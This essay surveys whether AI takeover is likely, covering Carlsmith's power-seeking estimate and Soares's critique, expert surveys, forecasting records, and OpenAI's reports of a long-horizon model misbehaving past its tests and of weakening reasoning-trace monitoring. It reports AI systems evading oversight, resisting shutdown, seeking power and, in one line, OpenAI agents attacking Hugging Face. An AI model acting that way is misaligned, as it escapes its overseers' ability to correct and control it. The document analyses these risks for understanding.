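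In 2025 Geoffrey Hinton said that a baby and its mother were the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He suggested building something like maternal instincts into AI. A baby depends on its mother's attachment, which evolution has shaped over millions of years, and on relatives and laws when that fails. Developers would have to create a similar attachment through training, and it would have to survive as the system became more capable. Hinton's proposal therefore depends on alignment succeeding and offers no separate way to keep control if it fails.

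The baby also controls very little. It can make its mother get up at night, but it has no say in where the family lives. In Yampolskiy's terms this is delegated control, and by Chin and colleagues' definition the baby is hardly in control at all, because it cannot set goals for the household. Children usually grow up and take charge of their own lives, whereas people might never catch up with a superintelligence. If AI looked after humanity this way permanently, it would have taken over, even though people might live very well.

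### What researchers and laboratories report

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by 29 countries, the United Nations, the OECD and the European Union. Computer Weekly reports that the report found AI systems were not yet capable of causing a loss of control, and that there was too little evidence to tell when or how they might become so. According to Inside Privacy, a system would need to evade oversight, carry out long-term plans and resist shutdown to escape everyone's control. The experts disagreed widely about the danger; ASIS International notes that some called such a loss of control implausible, while others took it seriously.

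Their assessment dates from February, before the acceleration in AI development that Dario Amodei described in September. In July, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* still listed basic tasks as research topics, including how to define a system's purpose and how to verify that it works as specified. It also had a separate section on assessing loss-of-control risks.

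That month OpenAI reported in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that a model able to work on a task for a long time had misbehaved during limited use by staff, in ways that the company's earlier tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, devised new tests, improved the model's alignment and monitoring, and then restored limited access. This is control in Chin and colleagues' sense, since people noticed a problem, decided what to do and acted. But they noticed only after they had started using the model, and a more dangerous one might not have left them time to correct the mistake.

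*An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, distinguishes two kinds of alignment. An AI has goal alignment if it tries to do the task people give it. It has value alignment if it also acts on good principles when its instructions conflict or its situation is new. He considers value alignment more important in the long run. The main difficulty, he writes, is that developers teach values in one set of situations and cannot be sure how the model will apply them in others.

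Pachocki finds weaknesses in both of the main ways to train models for alignment. The first is to reward a model when its behaviour fits a set of written principles. This often works well, but it depends on training that covers the right situations. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they followed a rule against manipulating people but violated the spirit of their training in other ways. The second is to build on the good behaviour that a model has learned from human writing, but later training on very hard tasks can teach the model to bend its principles to suit the goal.

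Pachocki considers GPT-6 Astra significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, but he warns that alignment may not improve faster than intelligence does. OpenAI has relied heavily on reading the reasoning that its models write out as they work, and its evaluations indicate that this is becoming a less reliable guide. Pachocki thinks researchers may be able to fix that. But he doubts that they will soon develop a satisfactory theory of how models carry their training over to new situations, at least without help from more powerful AI.

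These problems explain Pachocki's warning that no laboratory is ready to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. The warning is somewhat credible because OpenAI would gain from persuading customers and governments that it had solved alignment. Pachocki does not call the problem unsolvable, and OpenAI plans to build an automated researcher to help with it. People would then have to judge that researcher's alignment work without a tool like Lean to check it.

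In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), OpenAI said its staff still set research priorities and "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". People also remain involved because the agents need them. More than half of the tasks that took agents four to eight hours to complete successfully required a person to step in at least once. As agents come to need less help, OpenAI will have to decide whether to keep people involved even when that slows the work down.

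## What forecasts and expert surveys can show

Whether people keep control depends on decisions like OpenAI's, made by many companies and governments. One way to estimate the overall danger is to divide it into steps, give each step a probability and multiply the probabilities. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) used this method to estimate the risk of AI seizing control. Carlsmith, a philosopher, was then working at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research.

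### Carlsmith's six steps

Carlsmith considered AI systems that make plans, understand what they could gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at work that brings power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. He estimated how likely each step was by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had happened.

| Step | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable to build | 65% | 65% |
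| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| The result is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically reduces the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

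The full calculation is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith gave every step at least a 40 percent chance, but multiplying the chances together gives only about 5 percent. The last step hardly matters here, because a seizure of power would be a takeover even if the future turned out well.

In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 percent. Progress since then has made the first two steps look much more likely than they did in 2021. If both are certain and his other four figures stay the same, the combined probability is just under 10 percent.

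Carlsmith did not trust his numbers much. When he tried low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood. He also doubted the whole exercise, because detailed pictures of the future usually turn out to be wrong and most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

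### Whether multiplying gives too low an answer

In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares argues that multiplying the probabilities of a series of steps pushes the final estimate down, because people who want to sound reasonable avoid extreme probabilities. If they give every step about 50 percent, the result is 12.5 percent for three steps and 1.6 percent for six, whatever the subject. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages at which Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination could fail. Giving Trump an even chance at each stage led to an estimate of about 2 percent, but he won the nomination.

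The error is largest when the steps have a common cause. Suppose companies and governments are careless in half of all possible futures, where each of six steps has a 90 percent chance. In the other half they are careful, and each step has a 10 percent chance. Taken alone, every step has a 50 percent chance, so simple multiplication gives 1.6 percent. The correct answer is

½ × 0.9⁶ + ½ × 0.1⁶ ≈ 27%

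Once the first step has happened, the world is probably one of the careless ones, and the chance of the second step rises to 82 percent. Carlsmith's figures are meant to allow for this, since each assumes that the earlier steps have happened. But he admits that people struggle to imagine how much they would change their minds after each step, and he told Soares that he had considered raising his figure for the fifth step for this reason.

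Soares gave his own estimates for a three-step version of the argument that Carlsmith had put in an appendix.

| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
| Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive | 35% | 95% |
| Dangerous systems in use cause an existential catastrophe by taking power from people | 20% | 95% |
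| All three | 5% | 77% |

When Soares estimated all six steps instead, his total fell to 69 percent. He took the drop as a sign that he had made the same mistake, and said his real estimate was higher than either figure.

Carlsmith replied that some predictions do require many things to all happen. For example, winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack is too unlikely to worry much about. His estimate stayed at about 5 percent when he cut the steps from six to three, though he conceded that he had grown used to the longer version. The number of steps therefore explains only a little of the gap between his estimate and Soares's. If such systems become possible by 2070, Carlsmith's figures imply a 7 percent chance of catastrophe and Soares's imply 90 percent. They differ mostly because they disagree about how hard alignment is and how well people would respond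 to early failures.

Soares is more convincing when he says that several routes can lead to the same outcome. Carlsmith calls his estimate a lower bound, and it covers only systems that seek power against people's wishes. Displacement and handover could happen without such systems, so a low estimate for one kind of takeover doesn't show that takeover in general is unlikely. For example, if seizure had a 5 percent chance, displacement 10 percent and handover 10 percent, and the three were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 23 percent.

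### What the surveys found

The largest published survey of AI researchers on this subject is Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which first appeared in 2024. In October 2023 they questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38 and 51 percent of respondents gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

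In one version, researchers estimated the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the median of the 1,321 answers was 5 percent. The mean was higher, at 16.2 percent, because a minority gave very high figures. Answers ranged from 0 to 100 percent, but at most about one researcher in twenty gave a figure above 70 percent. At least about one in twenty answered zero or almost zero.

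Few AI researchers in 2023 thought disaster was nearly certain. But they were not asked what would happen if someone built superintelligence. A researcher who was sure that superintelligence would take over if built, but saw only a 5 percent chance that anyone would build it, would have answered 5 percent. The survey is therefore much better evidence of whether researchers thought a takeover was inevitable than of whether they thought it would be inevitable if someone built superintelligence.

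Forecasters who spent longer on the problem did not agree either. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). Hadshar (2023) reports in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* that 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in several stages of discussion over four months. Kauk notes that the two groups' estimates of the danger from AI still differed roughly tenfold.

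The Forecasting Research Institute now questions a regular panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked them about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median answers for a slow scenario, in which AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

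| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures measure deaths rather than loss of control, so they would exclude a peaceful AI takeover but include a plague that terrorists released with an AI's help. The superforecasters thought a smaller disaster was likely. Their median estimate was a 70 percent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62 percent among the experts and 35 percent among the public.

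Survey results depend heavily on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event gave a median answer of around 50 percent to a similar question before the event, ten times the researchers' figure. People who go to a talk about AI destroying humanity are more likely than others to be worried about it, and the question was also slightly different.

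Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question, and their median answer was 10 percent. Nine-tenths of the answers were between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, a far narrower range than the researchers'. This agreement is weak evidence, because the models were trained on many of the same texts, probably including the published surveys. Eighteen percent of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasts.

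### Estimates from well-known researchers

Public figures often give much higher numbers than the median researcher. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the probability of "doom", including 10 to 20 percent from Geoffrey Hinton, 20 percent from Yoshua Bengio, more than 95 percent from Eliezer Yudkowsky and 99.9 percent from Roman Yampolskiy. It warns that many of the estimates give no date and that people mean different things by "doom". For example, it lists 46 percent for Paul Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, but in the 2023 post where he gave that figure, it was his probability that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI. He put the probability of AI takeover at 22 percent.

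People inside the companies became more openly alarmed in September 2026. After a colleague resigned over similar fears, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI "could kill all humans" (CBS News, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*, 2026). Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026).

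*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects other estimates. Hubinger's figure was for the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50 percent without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 percent within three years, but only if there was no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Of the three, Williams's estimate most plainly assumes that people could change the outcome.

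These statements deserve attention because the speakers can see systems that the public cannot. But journalists report on the researchers who speak out, and a researcher who thinks the risk is 1 percent has little reason to do so. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports broader evidence from a new survey, in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced development. The survey shows that unease is widespread, but not how likely the researchers think a takeover is, since a person can want to stop something even if the chance of disaster is small.

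### The record of AI forecasts

I. J. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, which was much too early. Recent forecasters have mostly expected progress to be slower than it was. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most. AI experts underestimated it less, and only the heads of AI companies tended to be too optimistic. A forecaster who expected the company heads' six-month predictions to come true in six to eighteen months would have done well.

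| Forecast | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd's, for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems | 32% solved by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd's, for LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters', for the combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

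Todd expected faster progress than most forecasters did on both tests. He thinks his forecasts were wrong partly because he could not tell in early 2025 whether a recent acceleration would last, and set them about halfway between the old trend and the new one.

The researchers' worst miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 of them estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, and their median answer was about 2054. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved one of the seven, the Riemann hypothesis, 28 years before that date. Todd had given such a result a 7 percent chance by the end of 2027.

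Some forecasts were more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median predictions in one survey were mostly close. Respondents expected AI to solve 40 percent of FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and it solved 40.7 percent. Their predictions for Cybench, a test of hacking skill, were 20 percentage points too low. Forecasters can apparently predict results well a year ahead when a test has a clear trend. The errors that Todd describes came mostly from looking further ahead or expecting the trend to slow.

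People are also too sure of their forecasts, whatever they predict. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked readers for ranges they were 90 percent sure contained the right answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and so far apart that at most half could be right. Carlini's *Forecasting AI 2025 update* reports this overconfidence on every question. If people's ranges are that unreliable for a programming contest two years away, 99.9 percent confidence about the fate of humanity needs much better support than the forecaster's certainty.

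### Why predicting ability is different from predicting takeover

An AI takeover is harder to forecast than AI test scores, which forecasters can predict by extending the trend in past scores and check within months. There are no past AI takeovers to extrapolate from, and the outcome also depends on things that ability tests don't measure, such as what goals training produces and whether governments act in time.

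Todd's own review shows that AI's abilities can grow faster than expected without large economic effects. Most forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do, but they correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. Todd also estimates that events have moved 70 to 90 percent as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario that many readers considered wildly aggressive when it came out in 2025. That makes it one of the better forecasts of progress. But *AI 2027* has two endings. In one, AI kills nearly everyone, and in the other, a small group of people slows development, aligns its systems and keeps control. The accuracy of the shared opening doesn't show which ending is more likely.

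It would take a long time to find out who is good at forecasting takeover. Suppose one expert gives it a 10 percent chance in the next decade, another gives it 1 percent, and a listener thinks each is equally likely to be right. After ten years without a takeover, the listener should still put the chance that the first expert was right at about 48 percent, because both experts thought a takeover unlikely. A forecast of 70 percent within three years is easier to test. If the other expert had said 1 percent, three years without a takeover would cut the listener's confidence in the first from 50 percent to 23 percent. Even that result would say little about Williams's forecast if governments had imposed rules in the meantime, since he assumed they would not.

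Forecasts about regulation can be hard to score. The institute's experts gave a 50 percent chance that, by 2030, the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On June 12, 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The institute could not count this because Anthropic had already released the models. A forecast of an AI takeover would be far harder to score, especially if people lost control to AI but kept their elections and job titles.

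Mistakes about progress still affect estimates of risk. The institute's median risk estimates are 2 percent for slow progress and 10 percent for rapid progress by 2100. On those figures, someone who gives rapid progress a 20 percent chance should put the overall risk at roughly 3.6 percent. If news like the proof of the Riemann hypothesis raises that chance to 80 percent, the overall risk becomes 8.4 percent. So people who badly underestimated progress have a reason to raise their risk estimates, but that correction alone leaves them far from certainty.

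### Where optimists and pessimists part

If the two sides mostly disagreed about values, better forecasts would not help much. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of the disagreement in Lex Fridman podcast interviews from 2018 to 2026. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and sort these into types, such as causal premises, which are about how one thing leads to another ("competition makes companies careless"). They then paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and recorded the basic points on which each pair conflicted.

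| Type of premise | Share of all premises | Share of basic disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Causes | 29% | 40% |
| Forecasts | 11% | 26% |
| Present facts | 39% | 19% |
| Values | 17% | 11% |

Two-thirds of the guests' basic disagreements were about what will happen and what causes what, and the rest were about definitions. Guests spent much of their time on present facts but seldom disagreed about them.

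Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the present state of the technology, but they expect AI to develop differently. LeCun expects gradual improvement. He thinks that new discoveries will spread too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead, and that people's own AI assistants will block manipulative AIs much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy expects systems that rewrite themselves, and compares permanent safety to keeping the most complex program ever written free of bugs for a century. LeCun relies on the history of countermeasures catching up with new threats, but Yampolskiy answers that this history covers only threats that people survived.

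Koçak and colleagues summarize the wider dispute as one between design and emergence. Optimists tend to see AI as a product whose behaviour its makers can anticipate, while pessimists see it as a process that produces unforeseen abilities and failures. The most common optimistic argument was that there is no credible path to superintelligence in the near future. The results of 2026 have made that argument much harder to defend. The argument that AI lacks harmful drives because people design it does not depend on slow progress in the same way.

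Podcast guests are not a random sample of experts. Language models did most of the sorting, though two people checked 200 of the extracted arguments and found nothing invented. Koçak and colleagues also cite an earlier project in which opposing experts spent months working through the question together. That project, too, traced the dispute to forecasts and causes, and few participants changed their minds. Evidence can settle some of these disagreements, such as how suddenly abilities appear, but it may not show whether people could recover from a serious loss of control until one has happened.

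### What would justify the word "inevitable"

If takeover requires six steps, each needs a probability of about 99.8 percent on average for takeover to be 99 percent likely. No survey or forecasting record comes close to supporting probabilities that high. An argument for unconditional inevitability would need something stronger, such as a proof that no safe design exists, together with good evidence that no government could stop unsafe designs. The known impossibility proofs show only that no method can check every program. The evidence about governments consists of a few precedents, some suggesting that they could stop unsafe designs and others suggesting that they could not.

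The conditional claim requires less evidence because it assumes that superintelligence is built. Researchers could gather evidence for it by trying many alignment methods on increasingly capable systems. If every method failed, and failed worse as the systems improved, a figure like Soares's 90 percent would become much easier to defend. It would become harder to defend if some methods kept working. Even after a long run of failures, an untried method might still work.

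Confident reassurance has the same problem. Suppose someone accepts Carlsmith's other figures but puts the total below 0.1 percent. They would then have to put the chance that large-scale power-seeking by AI grows into a permanent loss of human power below 0.8 percent, instead of 40 percent. That requires more than 99 percent confidence that people would recover from an AI attack that did a trillion dollars of damage, and nobody has the evidence for that. Someone could also reach a low total by doubting several steps at once, but they would need a reason for each doubt.

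Uncertainty alone can't tell us the probability of takeover, because the result depends on how we divide the outcomes. Someone who treats takeover and no takeover as equally likely would say 50 percent, while someone who knows no more but treats seizure, displacement, handover and no takeover as equally likely would say 75 percent. Uncertainty is still a reason to distrust both Yampolskiy's 99.9 percent and the answers of zero in the 2023 survey.

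A takeover by any particular route needs several things to happen, and preventing it may need only one of them to fail. That favours lower estimates for each route, but less so for all the routes together. If people prepare for a takeover that was never going to happen, they lose money and some years of faster progress, including cures that come too late for some patients. But if they fail to prepare for one that was coming, they may have no chance to correct the mistake. A government can therefore have good reason to act on a 5 percent risk, just as families insure their houses against fires they do not expect.
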